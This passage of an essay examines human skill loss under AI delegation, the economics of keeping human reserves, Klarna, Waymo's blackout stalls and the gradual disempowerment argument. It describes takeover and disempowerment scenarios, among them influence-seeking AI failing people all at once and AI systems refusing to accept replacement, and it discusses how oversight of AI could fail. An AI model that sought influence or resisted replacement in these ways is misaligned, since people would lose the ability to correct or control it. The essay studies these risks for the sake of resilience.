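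Complete dependence, with H at 0 and D at 1, is very hard to leave. Once the AI is removed, people at zero capability gain 0.0005 per step, about 25 times less than the 0.013 gained by people at H = 0.5. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need "centuries" of practice to recover. Their equation does not support this, because learning speeds up as people improve. By that equation, it takes about 92 steps to get from zero to half capability without AI, though elsewhere they report 78. If a step is a month, ten years of complete delegation would lower capability from 0.8 to 0.02, and about eight years of practice without AI would bring it back to 0.8.

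In this model, people who stop using the AI regain a skill about as fast as they lost it. They stay dependent because they have no reason to stop. Each day, an AI with a capability of 0.9 looks like the obvious choice to someone with a capability of 0.02. A real society might recover more slowly than the equation implies, since its teachers could be dead and its manuals lost.

The evidence behind the values is thin:

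- **γ, δ and ε** have no measurements behind them, so the strength of the pressure to follow others is a guess.
- **β**, the speed of forgetting, comes from one observed decline in each field. For endoscopists, Park and colleagues treat the whole fall in the Polish detection rate as lost skill, though it may have had other causes. For pilots, they turn a 38 percent failure rate in a simulator into a 38 percent loss of capability, on the assumption that nearly all of them could once do the task.
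- **α**, the speed of learning, comes out at 0.013 when they fit the model to school mathematics scores and internet use in 15 countries. The simulations use 0.05.

Their best-known result is that human capability collapses once K passes about 0.85. In simulations of 100 people, capability ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. But the simulations also include the share of tasks that the AI can do at all, which is not in the equations. Without it, the equations give an almost total loss of capability from the same starting point even when K is just under 0.8, while in the simulations people keep over 80 percent of full capability at that value. Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis", and nobody should base policy on it. The model is more useful for explaining how people who are better than the AI could end up depending on it.

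### Speed in war

*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that rival states' plans to use AI in every part of warfare push US forces to adopt it faster, to keep their advantage and deter an attack. Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University, also warn that the hurry can leave less patience for evaluation and debate. Their essay has no battlefield evidence or measurements, so it can't show how valuable speed is.

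The risk of waiting for a human decision depends on how long the decision takes compared with the time available. Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds, so an officer who needs 20 seconds to confirm the target still leaves time to shoot. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in about 28 seconds, and the same 20-second delay could lose the ship. A staff choosing targets for next week could spend an hour on review with almost no disadvantage, unless the targets are likely to move. Speed is therefore a strong reason to automate some kinds of defence but a weak reason to automate most planning.

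Removing the human step can also kill people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the aircraft as enemy missiles, and the operators trusted it. Their presence made little difference because they did not have the time or information to disagree.

Human judgment is not always better than a computer's under pressure. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew believed it was descending to attack. A rule requiring human approval for every shot would not have saved the airliner, but an automatic check that blocked shots at climbing aircraft might have.

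Escalation is a stronger reason to keep people involved, because it can turn one error into a war. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. If both sides automate their responses, one side's false alarm could set off the other's defences, and their reaction would seem to confirm the alarm before the two sides' leaders had time to telephone each other. Annett and Giordano want military planners and war games to consider how AI affects commanders' view of a threat and how fast they decide, since both influence escalation.

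Even where speed matters in battle, an army can let the machine act quickly and still keep its officers able to act themselves, because they can practise in peacetime without slowing anything down in a war. Practice does take money and training days, and the US Navy's commanders in the western Pacific gave up training days when they wanted more ships at sea. But a military rival is also a reason to keep a reserve. Unlike a payroll firm's competitor, an enemy tries to jam, deceive or destroy the systems that an army relies on, and will choose the worst moment to do it. In the payroll game, this corresponds to a higher chance of an outage, which made keeping the reserve the better choice. The Naval Academy brought back the sextant partly because of jamming and hacking.

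### Klarna and the firms that keep people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known business to have backed away from replacing people with AI, though less than the headlines suggested. In early 2024 it introduced a customer service chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, that it said did the work of 700 human agents. It also stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that Klarna now wanted customers always to be able to talk to a human.

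Klarna's new recruitment drive had begun with two freelance agents. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first" and would continue not to replace employees who left. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna was already outsourcing work to human agents, so at least some of the new recruits would replace other people rather than the chatbot. Within days, Siemiatkowski disputed reports that Klarna was retreating from AI, and OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reported that he was giving AI more customer service work.

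Later events fit his account. In *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (2026), Munis reports that Klarna had shrunk from more than 7,000 employees in 2022 to under 3,000, and that the chatbot was doing the work of 800 agents. Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, without layoffs, because about a fifth of the staff leave each year. Meanwhile, Klarna (2026) announced that its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 38 percent higher than a year earlier.

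Klarna shows that a firm can spend more on people without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It could do this because customers notice bad service and may pay for better. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes Klarna's human agents as becoming a scarce resource for complicated cases and premium members. This is one way to sell reliability, and the agents stay in practice because they handle the hardest cases every day.

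But having people to answer the telephone is different from having a reserve that could take over if the chatbot failed. The remaining agents would then have to do the work of about 800 more, and Klarna has published no test of whether they could. Customers find out within a minute whether a person will answer, but they have no similarly quick way to check whether their payroll provider could pay them without its software. A provider that keeps a reserve will therefore have trouble charging for it. In the payroll game, customers paid extra only for a proven reserve. A firm could prove its reserve by running drills with the AI switched off and publishing the results.

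Some of the pressure to automate also comes from managers' beliefs about their rivals. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64 percent said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. AI has improved a great deal since that survey, and projects started now may well do better. Still, a firm that cuts its reserve because it assumes its rivals are about to cut theirs may be responding to a price war that has not begun.

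Where an outage would be dangerous, regulators often don't let individual firms decide whether to keep reserves. Airlines must put their pilots through simulator training, and no airline can save money by flying with one pilot. American nuclear power stations must regularly retrain and test their reactor operators. Grid operators pay some power stations to stand ready in case others fail. Firms in these industries compete, or at least watch their costs, yet they have kept their reserves for decades.

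A rule like this can benefit the firms that have to follow it. In the payroll game, each firm earns 17 if both must keep a reserve and 16 if both are free to cut, so both would have reason to support the rule. The rule would be less attractive if a foreign rival could serve the same customers without following it. Armies are in the hardest position because no regulator has authority over both sides, and neither side can easily check how well the other's officers would manage without AI.

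## From lost skills to lost control: the gradual disempowerment argument

If a payroll firm has no reserve staff, an AI failure may leave its clients' employees unpaid for a few weeks. A whole society that depended on AI in a similar way might never be able to end that dependence. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Charles University in Prague, and five colleagues make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their account, this could happen without any AI disobeying anyone, and people mostly have sensible reasons for each thing they hand over to AI.

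### How the argument runs

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, governments and cultures treat people as well as they do. People exert some influence deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions cannot run without them. Employers have to offer wages that someone will accept, and rulers need soldiers and clerks to carry out their orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but legislators got in and voted against martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

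It is hard to know how much of people's influence depends on their labour being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway's government has a large income from oil and still answers to its voters, probably because the country was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. So institutions can keep serving people whose labour they don't need, at least for some decades. But no country has tried doing without nearly everyone's work. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and Norway still needs its teachers and police.

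AI could make employers and governments much less dependent on people's cooperation. An employer whose AI does most of the work loses little in a strike, and a government with automated weapons does not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. Competition then penalises those who hold back from using AI, although how much depends a good deal on regulation and on who pays when the AI fails.

Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become harder for people to use one kind of influence to protect another, for example by voting for a law that reserves some jobs for humans. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Many rich countries raise roughly half their tax revenue from wages. If AI companies did most of the work and paid most of the taxes, a law that slowed AI would reduce the government's revenue. Voters might also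 get much of their news from those companies' products.

Eventually, people might have too little money, political power or force to reverse the process, even if nearly all of them wanted to. In the extreme case, they might not be able to get land or food. Kulveit and colleagues therefore count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

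### Earlier versions

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected machine learning to be much better at pursuing goals people can measure than the goals they care about. A police force might become very good at reducing reported crime while actual crime continued. As more of society ran this way, people would find it harder to work out what was going wrong. Christiano also described a more violent outcome, in which AI systems that had learned to seek influence all failed people at about the same time.

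Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) gives competition a larger role. In its scenario, companies automate their management as well as their workforce and trade mostly with one another. Any company that slows down for the sake of people loses business to the rest. The companies eventually use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, although nobody decided that they should.

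In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika come closest to discussing lost skill. They use "enfeeblement" for a future in which people have handed so much to machines that they have little reason to learn and can no longer govern themselves.

### What lost skill adds

People can lose their influence without losing any skill. In January 1986, about 6,000 of Rupert Murdoch's newspaper workers in London went on strike. Murdoch dismissed them and printed his papers at a new plant in Wapping, where journalists could type their articles directly into a computer. The strikers could still set type as well as ever, but Murdoch published the papers without them, and they gave up after about a year. Annual typesetting drills would have kept them in practice but would not have restored their bargaining power.

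Lost skill matters more when people want to take the work back. The table shows how much of the argument depends on it.

| Claim | If people keep their skills | If people lose their skills |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | No change | No change |
| AI removes much of that need | Still true wherever AI is cheaper | Still true, and people have even less to bargain with |
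| Competition penalises those who hold back | Still true, and practice adds to their costs | Still true, and those who hold back also do the work badly |
| Economy, state and culture reinforce one another | Mostly true, though skilled people may notice harm sooner | True, with fewer people able to notice |
| The result is irreversible | Much weaker, unless people have also lost the power to act | Reversal takes years, even if people still have that power |

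Suppose a country votes in 2045 to take its electricity grid, tax office and hospitals back from AI. If enough people are still in practice, the change is expensive but could begin at once. Otherwise, the country has to spend years training people and keep the AI running in the meantime. During that time, whoever controls the AI can threaten to withdraw it, or can wait for the next election, which might reverse the decision.

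The United States made Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, until 1989, and then lost the ability to make it. When the government needed more after 2000, it had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Engineers took until 2008 to make usable Fogbank again, partly because the original process had introduced an impurity that the warheads needed, and nobody had written this down. They succeeded because the country still had plenty of other chemists, working laboratories and a government that could pay. A society that had delegated all of chemistry to AI would have had much less to start from.

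Even so, lost skill by itself only makes reversal slow. Children can learn skills their parents never had if someone or something can teach them, and an AI might be a very good teacher. Reversal becomes impossible only if something also stops people from taking the time to relearn. For instance, they might be unable to survive without the AI in the meantime, or unable to make its owners obey a law.

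### Controlling experts whose skills one lacks

People already control experts whose work they could not do themselves. Patients choose surgeons, shareholders appoint managers, and voters remove governments whose economic policies few of them could explain. People might be able to control AI in the same way, and the general loss of skill would then matter much less than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

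It does not always work with human experts. Between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England than expected at a typical hospital. Parents could not tell whether another surgeon would have saved their child. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, could compare its results with those elsewhere, and he spent years trying to get someone to act. The parents depended on an expert who was willing to criticise his colleagues.

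Outside experts helped the shareholders of the energy company Enron only when those experts had something to gain from finding a fault. The shareholders had auditors to check the managers, but the auditing firm, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts that hid large debts. It earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. Some of the first people to doubt the accounts were investors who had bet that Enron's shares would fall.

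Abraham Lincoln had almost no military experience when the American Civil War began, and he borrowed books on strategy to catch up. He could see without being a general that George McClellan kept failing to pursue the enemy, and he dismissed him in November 1862. Lincoln tried several others before he put Ulysses Grant in overall command in 1864. He could replace generals because the army had others and obeyed the president. Voters also judged Lincoln partly by results, and the capture of Atlanta two months before the 1864 election helped him win.

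In these cases, people without the skill relied on independent experts, results they could see, and the power to dismiss someone. All three would work differently if all the experts were AI systems.

AI systems might be easier to check against one another than surgeons are, because a model has no colleagues to protect and its user can ask the same question a thousand times or include test cases with known answers. But two models may make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI auditor misses 10 of every 100 false accounts. If a second auditor also misses 10 percent, but for unrelated reasons, the two together would miss about one. If both were trained on much the same material, the second might miss six of the same ten. Another copy of either auditor would catch very few of the accounts it missed. Measuring this overlap requires cases whose answers are known from another source, such as accounts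 already proved false in court, and people can't get new cases of this kind once they have no way to establish the truth without AI.

Anyone can see whether the lights are on or a patient has walked out of hospital, but few people can tell whether a pension fund will be solvent in thirty years. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that more things will become this hard to judge. "We won't understand finance, we won't understand politics, we won't understand science," he warned in comments quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Most people already don't understand finance, but it would be new for nobody to understand it. If an AI manager and an AI auditor then wrongly agreed that the pension fund was solvent, people might not find out until the payments stopped.

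The power to dismiss depends on other people's cooperation. When a company's directors dismiss its chief executive, the bank stops accepting that person's signature and a guard takes back the building pass. If AI systems run the bank and the doors, the dismissal takes effect only if those systems obey the directors. The directors need no technical skill for this, but they need either AI that reliably accepts being replaced or people in enough of those jobs to enforce the decision. They also need a replacement. If there are several AI suppliers, they can switch, though they may not be able to give up AI altogether.

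So in many fields, people without expertise could keep their authority after AI experts arrive, especially where failures are obvious and suppliers are independent. That authority is least secure where results take decades to appear. These examples also suggest that a few independent human experts can do a great deal for everyone else, as Bolsin did for Bristol's parents, who did not need to learn surgery themselves.

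### Objections to the wider argument

One objection is that an AI faithfully serving its users might protect them better than they could protect themselves. It could read every proposed law, warn a town that its water company was cutting corners and help thousands of customers complain together. In a 2025 *Guardian* essay, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, similarly urged people to use AI to organise and represent themselves while they still have influence. But he and his colleagues do not think loyalty to users is enough. A tobacco company's loyal AI would lobby for tobacco, probably with a larger budget than the company's critics have. An AI representative, like a lawyer, helps only if those it addresses have to listen, so the objection is strong where people still have votes and legal rights that officials must respect. It also gives people a reason to secure those rights early.

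Other critics doubt that this would happen so fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine its effects. They want institutional reform and argue that societies neglect resilience as a defence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say that even AI as capable as a person would not lead to a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

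Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argued in a lecture that people who think AI will inevitably come to run society have overestimated how fast it would displace humans (reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than there has been. This is good evidence against the faster versions of the argument, but weaker evidence against a gradual version, because people can keep their jobs while approving decisions they no longer understand. Ball also accepted that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people.

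Slow change gives people more time to respond, but they first have to notice the problem. The Finnish accounting firm, for example, noticed nothing for seven years.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of similar work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, identifies a shared assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose their place in society. The two may not be able to happen together, because AI companies need chip factories, power stations, stable governments and customers with money to spend. If disempowerment damaged any of these badly enough, progress might stall before people had lost everything. But by then AI might be running the factories and power stations, and its customers might be other companies. The assumption could hold, but the argument depends on it, and it is a forecast about technology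 as much as about society.

Measurement is a more basic problem. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the basis for saying that civilisation is now organised around human flourishing. If it is not, the decline may have begun long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker claim that institutions now respond somewhat to people, but without a measure of that responsiveness, nobody can tell whether it is falling. They call for such measures, including AI's share of the economy.

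In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He worries that millions of reasonable choices to delegate could add up to a situation where "no human is really deciding anything". His team modelled this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions.

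A group could lose control suddenly even if its members delegate to an AI one by one. If four members of a nine-person council that decides by majority always follow the same AI's advice, the other five can still defeat it, but only when they all agree. Once a fifth member starts following the AI, its recommendation passes every time, however the other four vote. All nine members still attend and vote, so the change doesn't appear in the minutes.

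Some of the proposed measures are hard to interpret. For example, people may override an AI less often because it has improved or because they have stopped checking it. Experiments on automation complacency give good reason to expect the second. Planting a few known errors among the AI's recommendations would help show whether people are still checking them.

For now, the hypothesis rests on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, and nobody can give a good estimate of its probability. The case for taking it seriously is that each mechanism already operates on a small scale, and that reversal could become difficult while people wait for clear measurements.

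### The dispute among AI companies

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing control without choosing to. In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) and whether people should give up some control on purpose.

Ball had already named the idea in his October lecture, where he described a "silent consensus" within the industry that AI will come to run companies and governments. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he added. A version of the lecture appeared on OpenAI's website in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

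Some people think the outcome could be good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on what to do with a godlike AI that people had found to be fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what was good for them. "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity," he wrote. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. Teslo objects that most of humanity has not consented to this. She also doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, partly because people who can no longer follow an AI's reasoning would struggle to verify its intentions.

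The argument became a dispute between companies on 25 November. Mills (2026), citing people familiar with internal discussions, reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic believed humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", and that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

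Executives at rival companies had been criticising the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Anthropic's spokesperson replied to Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

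Amodei wrote the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Castro reports that Altman had used the same phrase earlier in the month about a gradual handover.

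Amodei distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view of automating such tasks was "mixed". He thought it would save many lives, but that companies might have to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and might have to limit how far AI builds its own successors. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he then accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him about the slogans.

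All of these people have a commercial interest in how the public sees them. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only the week before. Outside observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with what Amodei has said publicly for years.

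Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear in law, but it offers little protection against gradual disempowerment. Suppose a welfare ministry uses AI to forecast costs, draft rules, answer the public and prepare court cases. Each is a task with a beginning and an end, and the minister still signs everything. After ten years, the ministry may have no officials who can write a different rule or explain what the current one does. Nobody will have handed governance to AI, yet the minister will have little choice but to sign. His rivals' slogans have the same weakness, because a company can call its AI a tool while its customers forget how to work without it.

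Competition could also push a company to break a limit it had sincerely set. Amodei himself said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought it was easy to oppose a handover in principle. But he saw organisations giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals, because those that embraced it had done best. This is one insider's impression, though his employer officially wants people to stay in control.

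Mowshowitz concludes that the AI companies have no stable alternative to a handover. The only alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is more hopeful that well-behaved AI could help people monitor other AI. But Mowshowitz says that even this approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

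Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. These reports would show how fast the companies were handing this work over to AI. They would be more useful if they also recorded whether the remaining researchers could still find a serious mistake in the AI's work, because Amodei and others are counting on those researchers to supervise it.

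## How much human competence to keep

An AI company that relies on its researchers to catch the AI's mistakes has to decide how many of them to keep in practice. Hospitals, banks and armies face the same decision. Keeping everyone able to do everything by hand would waste most of the benefit of the AI, while keeping nobody in practice could leave them helpless when it fails. In principle, an organisation should keep adding to its reserve until the next addition costs more per year than the loss it can expect to prevent, which is:

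chance of a failure in a year × hours the failure lasts × loss avoided per hour

### A worked example

Suppose a company delivers medicines to pharmacies, and an AI decides what each van carries and where it goes. The numbers here are invented. The AI has a 20 percent chance each year of a long outage, which lasts 40 hours on average, so the company can expect 0.2 × 40 = 8 hours of outage a year. Without staff who can plan deliveries by hand, it loses €40,000 in each of those hours. Keeping one of its office staff able to do this costs €30,000 a year. The first planner would handle the most valuable deliveries, so each additional planner would save less. Pharmacies and patients lose another €2 for every €1 the company loses.

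| Planner | Company's loss avoided per hour | Company's loss avoided per year | Everyone's loss avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €12,000 | €96,000 | €288,000 |
| Second | €8,000 | €64,000 | €192,000 |
| Third | €5,000 | €40,000 | €120,000 |
| Fourth | €3,000 | €24,000 | €72,000 |
| Fifth | €2,000 | €16,000 | €48,000 |
| Sixth | €1,000 | €8,000 | €24,000 |

A company that counts only its own losses should keep three planners, because a fourth would cost €30,000 and save it only €24,000. If it counts everyone's losses, it should keep five. A regulator could require the other two planners or make the company pay for the harm to its customers, as in the payroll game.

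Rare failures can justify a larger reserve if they last long enough. If an outage came once in fifty years but lasted 800 hours, about a month, the company could expect an average of 16 hours of outage a year and should keep five planners in its own interest. If the yearly chance were only 0.5 percent, the same calculation would justify two. With only two, however, the company would lose €16 million in a month-long outage. If it could survive a loss of no more than €10 million, it would need four planners, even though the average hours of outage justify only two. The chance of failure is also hard to estimate from experience, because a company whose AI had a 20 percent chance of failing each year would still have a one-in-three chance of going five years without a failure.

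Fast skill decay makes a reserve more expensive. If planners who never practise save only half as much, the company should keep two, for a net gain of €20,000 a year. If monthly practice costs another €6,000 per planner and keeps them fully effective, it should keep three and gain €92,000. But if skills faded so fast that staying in practice raised the cost of each planner to €70,000, only the first would be worth keeping. It might then be cheaper to have people plan a few real routes by hand every day, so that their practice also produces useful work.

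### When every car needs help at once

The medicine company example assumes that the company knows how much work its planners would face. An estimate based on ordinary days can be far too low, because the problems on those days are few and have unrelated causes. When a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis there needed help at the same time.

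Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Before proceeding, a car sometimes waits for a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems during the first hours of the blackout. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm.

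Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 percent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

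*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city received about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day, so the dispatchers had little time to spare.

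A hypothetical example shows how a queue like this can form. Suppose 800 cars each need help once every four hours, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The cars send 200 requests an hour, and six assistants can answer 360. In a blackout, each car meets six dark traffic lights an hour and requests help at one in five of them, which makes 960 requests an hour. The queue grows until about 500 cars are standing still and the 300 still moving send only as many requests as six assistants can answer. Each stopped car then waits over 80 minutes. Preventing the queue would take at least sixteen assistants, because the blackout raises the number of requests to nearly five times the ordinary level.

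The ratio of staff to cars is a poor guide to how a company would cope in a blackout. A larger fleet makes the total number of requests for help more predictable when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but it lengthens the queue when they need help for the same reason. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. At a city hearing two weeks later, Waymo declined to give the ratio or say when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

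Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called what happened an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). More assistants might not have been enough. According to commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have to free them in a particular order. Assistants who deal with one car at a time may find that difficult.

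Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the need for help. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in requests. In the invented example, if cars requested help at one dark light in fifty, they would send only 96 requests an hour, which six assistants could easily answer.

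On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco again, this time because of traffic from the more than 100,000 people who came for the fireworks. The same traffic kept tow trucks from reaching the stalled cars, which stayed where they were for two hours, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from the mayor citing reports that the manual overrides for emergency staff "did not work as designed".

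### Kinds of reserve

Nobody would expect Waymo to keep 3,000 taxi drivers on standby in case its software failed. Most organisations can keep a cheaper reserve than a full human replacement, but each kind has its own weakness.

| Reserve | Cost | What it covers | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual operation | Very high, since people must be able to do all the work | Almost any AI failure that leaves time to take over | A workload that has outgrown what people can do by hand |
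| Minimum safe service | Moderate: staff for urgent work only | Harm that cannot wait | An outage so long that the postponed work becomes urgent |
| Small expert corps | Low if several sites share it | Unusual faults, and training others afterwards | Many sites needing the experts at once |
| AI-off drills | Staff time and slower work on drill days | Skill decay, missing tools and unclear authority | A failure unlike the ones rehearsed, or too few trained people |
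| Second vendor | A second contract, plus testing and approval | The first vendor's outage, bankruptcy or withdrawal | A flaw both models share, or a network both need |
| Automatic safe stop | Engineering, and lost output while stopped | Failures too fast for people to handle | A situation where stopping is dangerous |

The medicine company could provide a minimum safe service by delivering only insulin, antibiotics and other urgent drugs. It would have to list these drugs beforehand, because during an outage every pharmacy would say its own order is urgent. After a week, patients would start running out of ordinary blood-pressure tablets, and the list would become too long for the minimum service to handle.

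A second vendor can reduce the number of planners worth keeping. Suppose a second AI costs €50,000 a year and can take over immediately, but a third of the outages start at a cloud provider that both vendors use. The company's expected outage falls from 8 hours a year to about 2.7, and only one planner is still worth €30,000 to it. With the second AI and one planner, the company is about €165,000 a year better off than with no reserve, compared with €110,000 with three planners alone. But the second AI has to be approved and running before it is needed, and the Pentagon's replacements for Claude were not.

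Two vendors that share no equipment can still make the same mistake. If both vendors' models learned an outdated rule about which medicines must stay refrigerated, the company could switch vendors and keep spoiling the same drugs. A pharmacist who knows the current rule would be a better backup, provided someone shows her the plan.

A stop that is safe for one machine can also endanger a city when many machines do it at once. One robotaxi that stops when it cannot proceed causes a small delay, but several stopped at the same junctions can block an ambulance. During the blackout, Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, which is a better way to stop but only works if the cars can reach the kerb.

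### Drills and the 72-hour test

A drill both measures what people can do without the AI and gives them practice. On a quiet day, the medicine company could have its planners plan a tenth of the next day's deliveries by hand while the AI planned the same deliveries in the background. A supervisor would compare the two plans before any van left, so that a planner's mistake did not harm patients. The company would record how long the planners took to produce a usable plan and how many urgent deliveries they missed.

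Later drills should be harder. The company could hold one without warning on its busiest day, with the best planner on holiday and one customer record wrong. Drills held only on quiet days would repeat the mistake of planning for average demand.

Some drills are only discussions in a meeting room. San Francisco's agencies want robotaxi companies to test their emergency plans with the city in such discussions, and also on the road if the city asks. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who may switch the system off, or that the emergency telephone number is out of date, but it cannot show how well anyone would do the work.

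Some AI safety writers have proposed a standard test of whether an institution can run for 72 hours under stress without AI. In a version for chemical plants, operators would switch off the AI that adjusts the process and sorts the alarms, but keep the ordinary controls and the automatic emergency shutdown. The plant would measure how long operators took to stabilize the process manually, how many errors they made, and what share of the staff had taken part in drills. In an imagined exercise included in the proposal, operators take much longer to stabilize the process than they expected. No plant seems to have published results from a real exercise.

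Three days is a useful length because it covers several shifts, so a plant could not pass by relying on its one experienced operator. It also reveals problems that appear only when people get tired or the paper forms run out. But the right length depends on the work. A pilot may have less than a minute to prevent a crash, while the Finnish accounting firm could have passed a 72-hour test and still failed to record its clients' tax differences, which took months to discover. In the medicine example, if outage lengths varied in a typical random way around the 40-hour average, about one in six would last more than 72 hours. An organisation should test for as long as it would need to restore or replace the AI, or at least rehearse the tasks that come due later.

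### Deciding before the AI arrives

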